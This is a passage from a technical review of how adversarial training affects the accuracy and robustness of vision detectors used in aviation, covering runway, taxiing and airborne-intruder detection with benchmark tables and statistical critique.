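For a recall of 80 percent measured on 19 aircraft, the standard error is about 9 points, so the usual 95 percent interval extends about 18 points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 1,500 aircraft. Comparing two detectors on the same images takes fewer, because only the aircraft that one detector finds and the other misses affect the comparison. Suppose adversarial training made a detector lose 3 percent of the aircraft it used to find and gain 1 percent that it used to miss. A test at the usual 5 percent significance level would need about 800 aircraft to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that net loss of 2 points.

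Even 19 is a generous count, because frames five apart in ordinary video are separated by only about a fifth of a second, so many of the 187 labelled aircraft must be the same aircraft in nearly the same place. Tang and Li guarded against the worst consequence by never putting frames from one video into both the training and the test set.

They also drew three random splits and report averages with standard deviations for the undefended detectors. The standard deviations in recall are 0.3 to 1.8 points, which is surprisingly small because chance alone should shift recall by several points between test sets of this size. Deviations this small would make more sense for repeated training runs on a single split. The table of attacked scores doesn't include standard deviations.

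For each detector, the pair tested both the best checkpoint on the validation set and the last one from training, then recorded whichever did better on the test set. This also inflates every clean score somewhat, and noisy ones most.

The LEVIR results are much more reliable. A tenth of that data set contains about 500 planes, 320 ships and 285 tanks, so one missed plane changes recall on planes by only 0.2 points. The changes on clean images, +0.6 and −1.3 points, suggest that this mild adversarial training has little effect on accuracy. But LEVIR consists of satellite-style images taken from directly overhead, and even an airport surveillance camera has a very different view.

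### Why mild adversarial training may cost nothing

Tang and Li attribute the higher clean scores to data augmentation, with the altered images acting as extra training examples, which help most when there are few real ones. Experiments with image classifiers provide good evidence for this. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on data sets of increasing size. With few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. The advantage shrank as the data grew, and eventually the adversarially trained networks did worse than ordinary ones.

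A simple model in the same paper explains where the loss comes from. Suppose that one strong cue in an image points to the right answer 95 percent of the time, and that thousands of faint cues each lean slightly towards it. A classifier that averages the faint cues can be more than 99 percent accurate. An attacker who shifts every faint cue by twice its lean reverses the average, and accuracy falls below 1 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack, provided the attacker's shifts are too small to flip that cue. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this model no classifier can have both advantages. If its clean accuracy is 1 − δ and the strong cue is right with probability p, its accuracy under attack is at most

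δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a model with 99 percent clean accuracy can be at most 19 percent accurate under attack. More training data doesn't raise this limit, because the faint cues are both useful and easy to manipulate.

With only about 114 training images, as in the airport experiment, many faint cues will be coincidences specific to those videos. Adversarial training discourages the network from using them, which can improve clean accuracy. With tens of thousands of varied images, more of the faint cues would be useful, and discouraging their use would lower clean accuracy.

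Adversarial training does not always help when the data set is small. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes an experiment on bird photographs with an attack that changes the lighting. With fewer than 200 training images, adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack, because the network became only slightly less sensitive to the attack while its ordinary errors rose by much more. The airport training set is also that small, so its size alone does not explain why adversarial training seemed to help.

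Tang and Li took their attack from *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021). In that paper, Chen, Xie and colleagues wanted to make detectors more accurate on ordinary images. Their training method chooses between a class attack and a position attack, as Zhang and Wang's does, and gives attacked images their own normalisation layers, as Li and colleagues' does. The engineer discards these extra layers after training, so every image goes through the clean layers. The detector therefore keeps its original size and speed and avoids the test-time problem of the runway study.

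Chen and colleagues tested this on EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors, with the full COCO data set. Clean mAP rose by 0.3 to 1.1 points, so the benefit isn't confined to tiny data sets. However, they chose between two versions of the attack for each detector and reported the better clean score, which may account for part of gains as small as 0.3 points. They measured robustness to natural corruptions such as blur, which is weak evidence of robustness to PGD. Using separate layers for the two attacks lowered clean accuracy, which they attributed to too strong a constraint on training.

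Tang and Li describe no separate normalisation, but they gave the attacked images a low weight and used a single attack step, which probably also limited the effect of adversarial training on the network. A defence against stronger attacks would need more steps and a higher weight, and the airport experiment doesn't show how those changes would affect accuracy or latency.

### Images from a taxiing aircraft

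Airbus collected suitable images with onboard cameras on 400 flights over two years. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) used this footage to study an experimental network. The network is a classifier rather than a detector, so it receives a small crop with an object already at the centre and labels it as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. It labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3 percent). The paper describes no adversarial training.

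Elboher and colleagues used a program that can prove that no perturbation of a given size changes the network's answer. The classifier was much more sensitive to noise, which may change each pixel independently up to a set limit, than to changes in brightness or contrast. For brightness, this is partly true by definition. A noise limit of 0.05 allows every pixel to be made lighter by 0.05, so a network can't be more robust to noise than to brightness at equal size. Still, adversarial training targets this kind of noise, and the 1,342 test images are closer to the number that a useful comparison would need.

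### Networks that follow the centreline

Most of the other research on taxiing concerns networks that estimate sideways offset and heading error instead of drawing boxes. The best-known is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. A camera on the right wing sends images to the network, and a simple controller turns the network's two estimates into a steering command. Researchers measure the error of the two estimates, or whether the aircraft stays near the centreline, since mAP and recall don't apply to these networks.

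Centreline networks are vulnerable to pixel attacks. In a simulation in *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026), a PGD attack on an undefended taxiing network steers the aircraft off the runway.

The closest thing to adversarial training for taxiing is an experiment in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022). It generates whole new scenes that make the aircraft hard to control, rather than adding small changes to pixels. The images come from the X-Plane flight simulator and show a runway in four conditions: afternoon, morning, overcast and night. Each condition has 44,000 training and 11,000 test images of 128 × 128 pixels.

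The scene generator is the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers v, here 500 of them, and to rebuild the image from the list. Changing v slightly changes the scene as a whole, for example its light or the visibility of the markings. For each afternoon image, Agarwal and Chinchali search for an altered list v̄ that minimises

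−J(v̄) + κ ‖v − v̄‖²

J is the control cost that results when the taxiing network is given the scene rebuilt from v̄. The second term penalises scenes that differ too much from the original, and κ sets how strongly. After 15 gradient steps, the program keeps the scene with the highest cost. It also keeps the original label, because the aircraft has not moved. In one example, the search blurred the centreline as if in fog.

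As printed, J adds up steering effort and the gap between the aircraft's path and the waypoint predicted by the network, not the true waypoint. The search therefore favours scenes that lead to awkward manoeuvres, which are usually but not necessarily scenes where the estimate is wrong.

Agarwal and Chinchali then retrained the taxiing network on the afternoon images plus the generated scenes. They compared it with four others: one trained on afternoon images only, one trained on both afternoon and morning images, one that used standard augmentation such as random changes in contrast and blur, and one that used CURL, a method that teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image.

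Under the original conditions, the retrained network did about as well as the afternoon-only network and slightly worse than the other three. On night images, which none of the taxiing networks had seen, its control cost was 36.2 percent lower than with standard augmentation, and its error in estimating the aircraft's position and heading was 89.2 percent lower. If the 89.2 percent refers to the squared error that the paper plots, the typical error in metres or degrees fell by about two thirds. On newly generated adversarial scenes, control cost was 41.7 percent lower and estimation error 69.1 percent lower.

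The night result has a serious weakness, which Agarwal and Chinchali acknowledge. They trained the scene generator on all four conditions, including night. The taxiing network never saw a night image directly, but the generator could supply scenes that looked like night, and the paper's map of the data places the generated scenes close to the real night images. Standard augmentation had no source of night-like scenes. The experiment shows that the search can find useful scenes among those a generator can already produce, which is a weaker result than preparing a network for conditions that nobody has recorded.

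The adversarial test scenes also come from a search against the network before it was retrained. The retraining used pre-generated attacks, and no new attack was run on the retrained network.

### Scenes and pixels

A pixel attack and a scene search can produce different sets of images. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel attack can change each colour value by about 3 percent of its range, which is too little to turn a sunny runway into a dark one. The scene search has no limit per pixel and can darken the whole picture. But it varies only 500 numbers, and its decoder produces only images that resemble its training data, so it can't reproduce the fine pattern that FGSM spreads over the 49,152 colour values of a 128 × 128 image.

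Resistance to one kind of change therefore doesn't imply resistance to the other. Agarwal and Chinchali report no test of the retrained taxiing network against FGSM or PGD, so its small loss on ordinary images relative to other training methods doesn't show how much a defence against pixel attacks would reduce performance. That loss is better read as the effect of preparing the network for bad weather and poor light.

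Other retraining experiments on TaxiNet give a rough idea of how large that cost can be. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues required the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. The original system did this in 55 percent of about 4,000 simulated runs and left the runway in 9 percent. It failed in the early morning, at a runway intersection, and on clear afternoons when the aircraft's shadow appeared in the camera image.

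Training a new network on the same number of more varied simulated images raised the success rate to 82 percent. A version with many more images from the intersection and the start of the runway reached 86 percent, but it did worse than the general versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues then trained the 82 percent network further with 20 percent more images. More general images raised its success rate to 85 percent, and images from conditions where it had failed left it at 82 percent. Images from the intersection alone reduced it to 73 percent, so concentrating on hard cases can reduce performance elsewhere by more than it improves those cases.

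*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports a more favourable result from the same system. Adding images of known failures cut by 20 percent the set of starting positions from which the aircraft would leave the runway, though some previously safe positions became unsafe. The controller sometimes corrected large errors in the network's estimates, while small errors sometimes grew until the aircraft left the runway. Evaluating adversarial training of a taxiing network therefore requires simulating the aircraft's path as well as comparing the average estimation error before and after training.

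### Work from 2025 and 2026

No adversarially trained taxiway detector appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Recent taxiing research mostly leaves the network unchanged and protects the aircraft in other ways. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), for example, puts a safety shield around a centreline network whose estimates may be wrong.

Later work has applied adversarial training to other images taken from above. *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (2025) reports large gains under PGD and high clean accuracy on satellite images, which agrees with Tang and Li's LEVIR results. *ARMOR* (2026) is closer to airport surveillance. It defends a detector that is trained on little data and finds cars in images from a stationary overhead camera. The attacker prints a pattern and fixes it to the car's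 roof. The tests include attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, which were absent from the airport experiment.

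## Controlled comparisons on general-purpose YOLO detectors

The runway study reports no score for the undefended network on clean images, and the airport study has only about 14 test images. Winter and colleagues avoided both problems by fine-tuning copies of the same detectors on clean and on attacked images, then testing them all on VOC2007, a set of everyday photographs with 4,952 test images. Training on attacked images lowered YOLOv3's clean mAP by 0.4 to 7.1 points, depending on the attack. Scores under attack rose by as much as 61 points, but the test attacks were almost certainly aimed at the undefended detectors, so these gains overstate the protection.

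### A control fine-tuned on clean images

The VOC2007 training data has about 5,000 photographs of 20 kinds of object. The controls, one copy each of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, were fine-tuned on the unaltered photographs, and the other copies were fine-tuned on attacked versions.

The control is necessary because fine-tuning can change a detector's accuracy even without attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Faster R-CNN's clean mAP from 79.3 to 80.4, so comparing with the original COCO detector would have understated the loss from adversarial training by 1.1 points. YOLOv3's mAP stayed at 75.8.

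Besides mAP, the benchmark reports two scores at the same IoU threshold of 0.50. The localisation score is an average precision that treats all classes as one, so wrong labels don't lower it. The classification success ratio is a form of recall, the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly.

The training images came from four attacks. CAA makes the detector mislabel an object and alters the rest of the picture to suit the false label, based on which objects usually appear together. EBAD also causes mislabelling, by combining gradients from several detectors and adjusting their weights according to the target detector's loss. OSFD distorts the internal features that a network uses to recognise objects, so the detector misses objects, mislabels them or detects ones that aren't there. PhantomSponges adds the same pattern to every image, which fills the detector's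 output with boxes around nothing.

The table gives clean mAP after training entirely on each kind of image, the largest pixel change on a scale of 0 to 255, and LPIPS, which measures the visible difference between two images by comparing their features in a trained network. Winter and colleagues found that changes were hard to see below an LPIPS of about 0.2 and clearly visible above 0.3. The number after CAA or EBAD is the attack's own strength setting.

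| Training images | Largest pixel change | LPIPS | YOLOv3, clean mAP | Faster R-CNN, clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (control) | 0 | 0 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| EBAD 10 | 10 | 0.11 | 75.4 | 76.7 |
| OSFD | 7 | 0.17–0.20 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| PhantomSponges | 90 | 0.23 | 74.1 | 78.1 |
| CAA 30 | 56 | 0.31 | 72.2 | 76.9 |
| EBAD 50 | 50 | 0.62 | 68.7 | 74.9 |

YOLOv3 lost the most after training on EBAD 50, falling from 75.8 to 68.7, a drop of 7.1 points or 9.4 percent. Its classification success ratio fell from 83.8 to 79.9, so it missed or mislabelled 20.1 objects in every hundred instead of 16.2, an increase of 24 percent.

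### Why stronger attacks cost more

The largest pixel change is a poor predictor of how much clean accuracy a detector loses. Training on PhantomSponges images, which change some pixels by 90, lowers YOLOv3's clean accuracy by only 1.7 points, while training on OSFD images, which change no pixel by more than 7, lowers it by 2.3. LPIPS is a better predictor for YOLOv3, whose accuracy loss rises with LPIPS in every row except PhantomSponges. The pattern is much weaker for Faster R-CNN, which loses the most accuracy after training on the fairly subtle OSFD images.

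Training on heavily distorted images plausibly lowers clean accuracy for two reasons. First, the detector in these runs is fine-tuned only on attacked images, and EBAD 50 images look very different from the photographs in the clean test. The YOLOv3 trained on them scores 70.0 on mildly attacked EBAD 10 images but only 68.7 on clean ones, which is consistent with it having adapted to altered images. Second, the detector may lose faint cues, as Tsipras and colleagues described for classifiers. A larger perturbation can overturn more of the cues that help on clean images, so the network learns not to rely on them.

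If too little training on clean photographs lowers a detector's accuracy on them, putting some back into the training set should help. Winter and colleagues tried training sets with 25, 50 and 75 percent attacked images and measured clean mAP for each.

| Detector and attack | 0% attacked | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, CAA 30 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| YOLOv3, EBAD 10 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
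| YOLOv3, OSFD | 75.8 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 72.8 | 73.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, CAA 30 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, EBAD 10 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 76.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, OSFD | 80.4 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 74.5 |

As expected, Faster R-CNN's clean accuracy falls steadily as the share of attacked training images grows. YOLOv3 follows this pattern only with CAA. With OSFD, it is less accurate on clean images after training on 50 percent clean images than after training on none. The simplest explanation is random variation between training runs, but the benchmark has no repeated runs to measure it. Batch normalisation could also be responsible, since mixed batches make it compute its statistics from clean and attacked images together. Either way, differences of about a point between YOLOv3 runs are too small to interpret, including the 0.4-point loss from EBAD 10, which might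 really be zero or nearly two points.

Winter and colleagues conclude that training entirely on attacked images is the better strategy, because mixing in clean images recovers little clean accuracy compared with the robustness lost. In their strongest example, YOLOv3 with CAA, reducing the attacked share from 100 to 25 percent raises clean mAP by 2.0 points but lowers the score under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0.

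The Faster R-CNN results support a different choice. Training with 25 percent OSFD images raises the detector's score under OSFD from 3.6 to 58.0, and training with 100 percent raises it to 67.4. The 25 percent set therefore gives 85 percent of the full gain, with 44 percent of the drop in clean-image score (2.6 of 5.9 points). For a detector that will rarely be attacked, the 25 percent set seems better.

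### Protection against attacks not used in training

Each row below is a YOLOv3 detector, and each column after the first is a kind of attack. All figures are mAP. The OSFD images in this table come from an attack on YOLOv3.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA 30 | EBAD 10 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (control) | 75.8 | 17.1 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
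| EBAD 10 | 75.4 | 38.1 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on a weak attack gives little protection against a strong one. The detector trained on EBAD 10 keeps almost all its clean accuracy but scores only 39.3 under EBAD 50. Protection carries over between attacks with the same aim. EBAD and CAA both change labels, and the detector trained on EBAD 50 does slightly better against CAA 30 than the one trained on CAA 30. Neither of these two detectors scores far above 50 under OSFD.

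Training on PhantomSponges produced the narrowest defence. The attack puts the same pattern on every image, so a detector can learn to ignore that pattern without becoming much more robust in general. The detector trained this way scores 73.0 on images with the pattern and 27.3 under OSFD.

Protection carried over less well with Faster R-CNN. Under an OSFD attack built on that model, copies trained on CAA 30 and EBAD 50 scored 38.0 and 33.7, while the copy trained on OSFD itself scored 67.4.

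Mixing two dissimilar attacks closes most of these gaps. Winter and colleagues attacked three quarters of the photographs with OSFD and the rest with EBAD 50, using each photograph only once. Compared with training on OSFD alone, this raised YOLOv3's score under EBAD 50 from 53.5 to 64.8 and left its score under OSFD almost unchanged. Its clean mAP fell from 73.5 to 73.0, which is well within the likely noise. Faster R-CNN benefited in the same way, scoring 65.8 under OSFD and 62.1 under EBAD 50. But its clean mAP was 74.3, which is 6.1 points below its control and more than twice the drop for YOLOv3.

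Two rows in the localisation results for the mixed sets appear to be swapped. On clean images, the mix with 75 percent OSFD has a higher mAP than the mix with 25 percent (73.0 against 70.8) but a lower localisation score (75.8 against 77.2). The OSFD-heavy mix also has the better localisation score under EBAD 50, although it contains far fewer EBAD images. Swapping the rows back resolves both oddities, and the full list of mAP scores in the paper's appendix matches the main mAP table. If the rows are swapped, the OSFD-heavy mix has a clean localisation score of 77.2, against 80.0 for the control.

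### The test attacks and the undefended detector

Winter and colleagues write that they tested the defended detectors against the same set of attacks they had used on the undefended detectors in the first half of the paper, and they describe no new round of attacks. The scores under attack would have been more informative if the team had generated new attacks against each defended detector.

The results fit this reading. Fine-tuning on clean photographs, with no attacked images, raised YOLOv3's score under EBAD 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the detector's better fit to the VOC photographs. A simpler reason may be that the attack was built for the weights as they were before fine-tuning. The paper's results for TOG, an older attack, show how much this can matter. TOG cut the mAP of the undefended YOLOv3 it was built on to 1.9, but a different undefended implementation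 of YOLOv3 still scored 59.5 under the same kind of attack.

Some defended detectors do better on attacked images than on clean ones. The YOLOv3 trained on OSFD scores 73.5 on clean photographs and 73.9 under CAA 10. A worst-case attack can't raise the score, because the attacker could always leave the image unchanged, so these images are not the worst case for the defended detector.

The OSFD results are probably the least inflated, because OSFD depends less on the exact weights. An OSFD attack built on YOLOv3 lowers the mAP of an undefended Faster R-CNN by 90.7 percent, and clean fine-tuning raised YOLOv3's score under OSFD only from 6.6 to 8.3. The rise from 8.3 to 69.1 after training on OSFD therefore shows real resistance to the existing attack. However, the 69.1 was not measured under adaptive attack, and a new attack on the defended weights could lower it considerably.

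### Higher costs with online training

Online adversarial training reduced clean accuracy far more in a comparable experiment. Lébé and colleagues used Zhang and Wang's method to train an SSD on the VOC photographs, and it lost 14.6 points of clean mAP, or 19 percent. A second version, which kept the batch normalisation layers of Zhang and Wang's design, did worse, with a clean mAP of only 46.6.

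Lébé and colleagues trained with tiny perturbations, limiting the total change to ‖δ‖₂ = 1 with colour values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over an image of 300 × 300 pixels, that moves each colour value by about half a level out of 255. The OSFD images in the CEA benchmark differ from the originals by an L2 norm of about 32, though those photographs are also somewhat larger. The much smaller perturbation, rebuilt for each update, was associated with a clean loss six times as large.

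Online training may not account for the whole gap, since SSD is an older design and the training schedules were different. But the direction of the gap makes sense, because a detector can learn to handle a fixed set of attacked images without giving up many useful cues, while online attacks keep targeting the cues it still relies on.

The protection also looks more modest when the tester attacks the finished detector directly. Under six such attacks with a total budget of 5, the better SSD scored between 15.1 and 38.4, while the undefended SSD never exceeded 1.7. These gains are large, but the defended detector still misses or mislabels most objects under attack.

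### Objectness-aware training

Choi and Tian ran an earlier experiment with online training on YOLOv4. They used two sets of road images: KITTI, whose 7,481 labelled images they split in half for training and testing, and COCO_traffic, the COCO images with eight kinds of object relevant to driving.

They first found that attacking the objectness loss did far more damage than attacking the class or position loss. With ten PGD steps and a budget of 8, the objectness attack lowered the mAP on KITTI by 55.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the class loss and 10.7 for the position loss. Attacking all three at once did about as much damage as attacking objectness alone.

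Choi and Tian then trained with single-step attacks and a budget of 4, using random starting points to make the single step more effective. They compared their objectness-aware method, which picks the most harmful of the three attacks for each image, with training on each attack separately, training on the combined loss, and Zhang and Wang's method. The table shows mAP under the ten-step objectness attack, also with a budget of 4.

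| YOLOv4 trained with | KITTI | COCO_traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Position attack | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Class attack | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Combined-loss attack | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Objectness attack | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Objectness-aware choice of three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

On KITTI, training on the objectness attack alone raised the score by 21 points. A more elaborate method that chose among three attacks, always including the objectness attack, raised it by only 14. Choi and Tian think that class and position attacks conflict with each other on KITTI, so adding them hinders training. On COCO_traffic, all the defended detectors scored within about three points of each other, and the objectness-aware method beat the plain combined loss by 0.2. The evidence for focusing on objectness during training therefore comes mostly from KITTI.

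The paper reports clean scores only for the undefended detectors, 80.1 on KITTI and 66.1 on COCO_traffic, so readers can't tell whether the 21-point gain came with a large loss of clean accuracy. The best defended detector scored 49.4 under attack, more than 30 points below the undefended detector's clean score of 80.1.

### Newer YOLO detectors and printed patches

Recent experiments on newer YOLO versions have mostly used adversarial patches, which are small patterns that an attacker can print and attach to an object. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount but can't change the rest of the image.

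Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, trained YOLOv10b on COCO for 100 epochs, with a 25 percent chance that each person in the training images carried a patch. They kept this share moderate because a detector trained on too many patches may learn that a patch is part of a person and report people wherever one appears. Average precision for people on clean images, averaged over the strict IoU thresholds, fell from 0.59 to 0.58. Because these figures are rounded, the loss could be between almost nothing and two points. New patches built against the hardened detector still worked.

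Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a fuller set of clean scores in *AdROD*. They use adversarial training as a baseline for their defence, which generates random variations of a detector while it runs. They trained one copy of a small YOLO on patches attached to people and another on patches attached to stop signs, then tested both on the clean COCO validation images.

| Small YOLO detector | Precision | Recall | mAP at 0.50 | mAP at 0.50–0.95 |
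|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 66.6 | 51.5 | 56.2 | 37.1 |
| Trained on patched people | 64.2 | 49.9 | 53.9 | 34.4 |
| Trained on patched stop signs | 63.4 | 50.3 | 53.9 | 34.6 |

Both copies lost 2.3 points of mAP at the usual threshold of 0.50, or 4 percent of the original score, and about 7 percent on the stricter average. The boxes evidently became less precise as well as less complete, and a comparison at 0.50 alone would largely hide the loss of precision.

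The stop-sign copy also shows that one kind of training may do little to protect other objects. The success rate of one strong stop-sign attack fell from 73 to 19 percent. The defence made no useful difference against two kinds of patch on people, whose success rates went from 69 to 68 percent and from 59 to 65 percent. For one patch on cars, the rate fell from 91 to 61 percent. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places the box badly.

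Altering training images can reduce accuracy even when no attack is involved. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) trained YOLOv5l6 with ordinary random changes such as shifts, rotations and patches of noise. Its mAP on the strict average was 46.5, compared with 47.0 without those changes. A full test of adversarial training would therefore include a second control trained with ordinary augmentation of similar strength.

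### From photographs to aviation images

The CEA benchmark resembles aviation practice in that engineers often fine-tune a COCO-trained detector on a smaller set of images from their own field. A runway team could easily repeat the experiment, including the clean control, with LARD images in place of VOC photographs, but it is much less certain that the loss would be the same size.

The benchmark's CAA and EBAD attacks mainly change labels, which can't happen in a runway detector with only one class. Training such a detector on EBAD 50 would reduce its clean accuracy to prevent an error it can't make, though it might still help against other attacks. CAA and EBAD matter more on the airport surface, where a detector must distinguish aircraft from vehicles and people. OSFD is a threat in both settings because it makes objects disappear. It cut the YOLOv3 control's localisation score, which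 ignores labels, from 80.0 to 5.2.

For a one-class detector, that localisation score is also the closest equivalent of ordinary mAP. On clean images, training on OSFD lowered it by 2.3 points and training on EBAD 50 lowered it by 5.5 points, so the accuracy loss from adversarial training doesn't come only from confused labels. But the score accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.50, which is far too loose for a landing system. The relative losses would probably be larger under a stricter threshold, based on the results of Wu and colleagues.

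The objectness results don't apply directly to newer YOLO detectors that have no objectness score, such as YOLOv10. Bayer and colleagues instead attacked YOLOv10's confidence for the target class, in both of its output branches. A team training one of these newer detectors to find runways would probably do best to train against attacks on the class loss, even though those attacks were among the weakest on YOLOv4.

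Winter and colleagues judge the clean loss small next to the gain under attack, but that depends on how often attacks happen. Take YOLOv3 trained on OSFD, which loses 2.3 points on clean images and gains 60.8 on attacked ones. If a share p of all images is attacked, the average score improves roughly when

60.8 · p > 2.3 · (1 − p)

which means p must exceed 3.6 percent, or about one image in 27. Attacks on real approaches are surely much rarer than that, so by this average the defence would do more harm than good. The average leaves out how the errors fall, however. An ordinary miss on one frame often corrects itself on the next, while an attack can hide the runway in every frame of an approach. To weigh the two, an engineer would have to count failed approaches instead of missed objects, and none of these benchmarks on separate photographs can supply that number.

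## Small and distant targets: indirect evidence for airborne intruders

Most objects in those photographs fill far more of the image than another aircraft does when it is still far enough away to avoid easily. No one appears to have published a test of an intruder detector trained on adversarial examples, so any estimate of how much such training would reduce performance in flight is an inference. The most useful measurements come from detectors of everyday objects. In one comparison, online adversarial training lowered clean AP by 36 to 38 percent on small objects and by 20 to 25 percent on large ones.

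Many studies examine attacks on airborne cameras, but mostly on cameras that look down. Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, review attacks and defences for optical, infrared and radar sensors, but they define aerial detection as observing a target from above, which excludes traffic at a similar altitude. Research on airborne intruders has concentrated on range, weather and camera noise.

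### Pixels on target

The width w of an object in an image depends on its real width S, its distance R and the camera's focal length f, measured in pixels:

w = f · S / R, with f = (W / 2) / tan(θ / 2)

Here W is the width of the image in pixels and θ is the horizontal field of view. A 60-degree camera with 2,448 pixels across has a focal length of about 2,120 pixels. An 11-metre wingspan at 2 kilometres is 2,120 × 11 / 2,000, or about 12 pixels wide. Many YOLO detectors shrink the image to 640 pixels across before processing it, which leaves about 3 pixels. The finest grid in these detectors usually has a stride of 8, or cells of 8 × 8 pixels, so the aircraft spans less than half a cell.

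| Target | Range | Width in the 2,448-pixel image | Width after resizing to 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft, 11 m wingspan | 2,000 m | 12 | 3 |
| Light aircraft, 11 m wingspan | 700 m | 33 | 9 |
| Boeing 737-800, 36 m wingspan | 2,000 m | 38 | 10 |
| Drone, 1 m across | 500 m | 4 | 1 |
| Runway, 45 m wide | 6,000 m | 16 | 4 |

Solving the formula for R gives the distance at which a target fills one cell. For the light aircraft, this is about 2,900 metres at full resolution but 760 metres after resizing.

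A far runway looks nearly as narrow as the light aircraft, but it is much taller in the image. From 6,000 metres out on a 3-degree approach, the camera is about 330 metres up, and a 3,000-metre runway spans about 39 rows of the full image, or 10 after resizing. A light aircraft seen head-on is about 2.7 metres tall and spans 3 rows, or less than one after resizing. The runway's position is also fixed and charted. Results for distant runways would therefore probably understate the difficulty of finding intruders.

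### Undefended intruder detectors

The largest public collection of intruder images is Amazon's Airborne Object Tracking data set (AOT), which has about 5,000 flight sequences and more than 3.3 million labelled frames. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) reports that the labelled objects cover between 4 and 1,000 square pixels in images of 2,448 × 2,048 pixels, and that the middle half of the recorded ranges lies between 600 and 2,000 metres. COCO classifies objects under 1,024 square pixels as small, so essentially every target in AOT is small by that standard.

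The AirTrack detection and tracking system keeps the full image resolution. It aligns two successive frames to cancel the camera's own motion, and a first network marks likely aircraft. A second network examines a crop around each of the four strongest candidates, and a third rejects false alarms. In flight tests, which included a helicopter flying towards a drone, the system had a more than 95 percent chance of tracking the intruder out to 700 metres. The ASTM F3442 standard for small drones requires 95 percent. Through the 60-degree camera, a light aircraft at 700 metres is 33 pixels wide, or about four cells, so tracking can become unreliable long before the intruder shrinks to a single cell.

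Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *AVOIDDS*, measured how detection declines with range. They made 72,000 images of intruders with the X-Plane flight simulator and trained a YOLOv8s, a small version of YOLOv8, without adversarial examples. The table shows its results, in percent, on the 7,200 validation images.

| Distance to intruder | Images | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–150 m | 856 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
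| 150–500 m | 3,629 | 96.0 | 94.2 |
| Over 500 m | 2,715 | 81.8 | 71.4 |

The farthest group makes up 38 percent of the images but accounts for about three quarters of the missed aircraft. Size also matters, with recall of 98.8 percent for the Boeing 737-800 and 84.4 percent for the Cessna Skyhawk. Even the farthest group consists mainly of fairly close aircraft. Smyers and colleagues drew the distances from gamma distributions with means of 400 metres for the two smaller types and 600 metres for the Boeing, which imply that only about 90 of the 72,000 images show an aircraft more than 2 kilometres away. Recall at 2 kilometres would almost certainly be much lower than 81.8 percent.

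The same group also simulated 8,640 encounters in which the two aircraft would come dangerously close if neither manoeuvred. With the YOLOv8s supplying the detections, 14.3 percent of the encounters still ended in a near mid-air collision (passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). A second detector, trained only on data from good weather near one airport, had higher recall (92.8 against 90.7 percent) but much lower precision, and its near-collision rate was higher, at 16.5 percent. A hardened detector that kept its recall by raising more false alarms might therefore still be less safe.

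Image noise greatly reduces detection accuracy on AOT. Arsenos, Karampinis and colleagues (2024) trained eight detectors on the dataset's clean images for *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection*. Their AP at an IoU threshold of 0.50 ranged from 35.7 to 69.3. Simulated sensor noise, averaged over four levels of severity, cut YOLOv5's score from 64.6 to 32.5 and YOLOv8's from 56.4 to 18.3. Under this noise, all eight detectors lost about half of their AP or more, and the worst lost 89 percent. Simulated rain and fog did far less damage to the YOLO models. An adversarial attack with changes of similar size should do more harm than random noise, because it targets the detector's weaknesses.

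### Why faint targets are at risk

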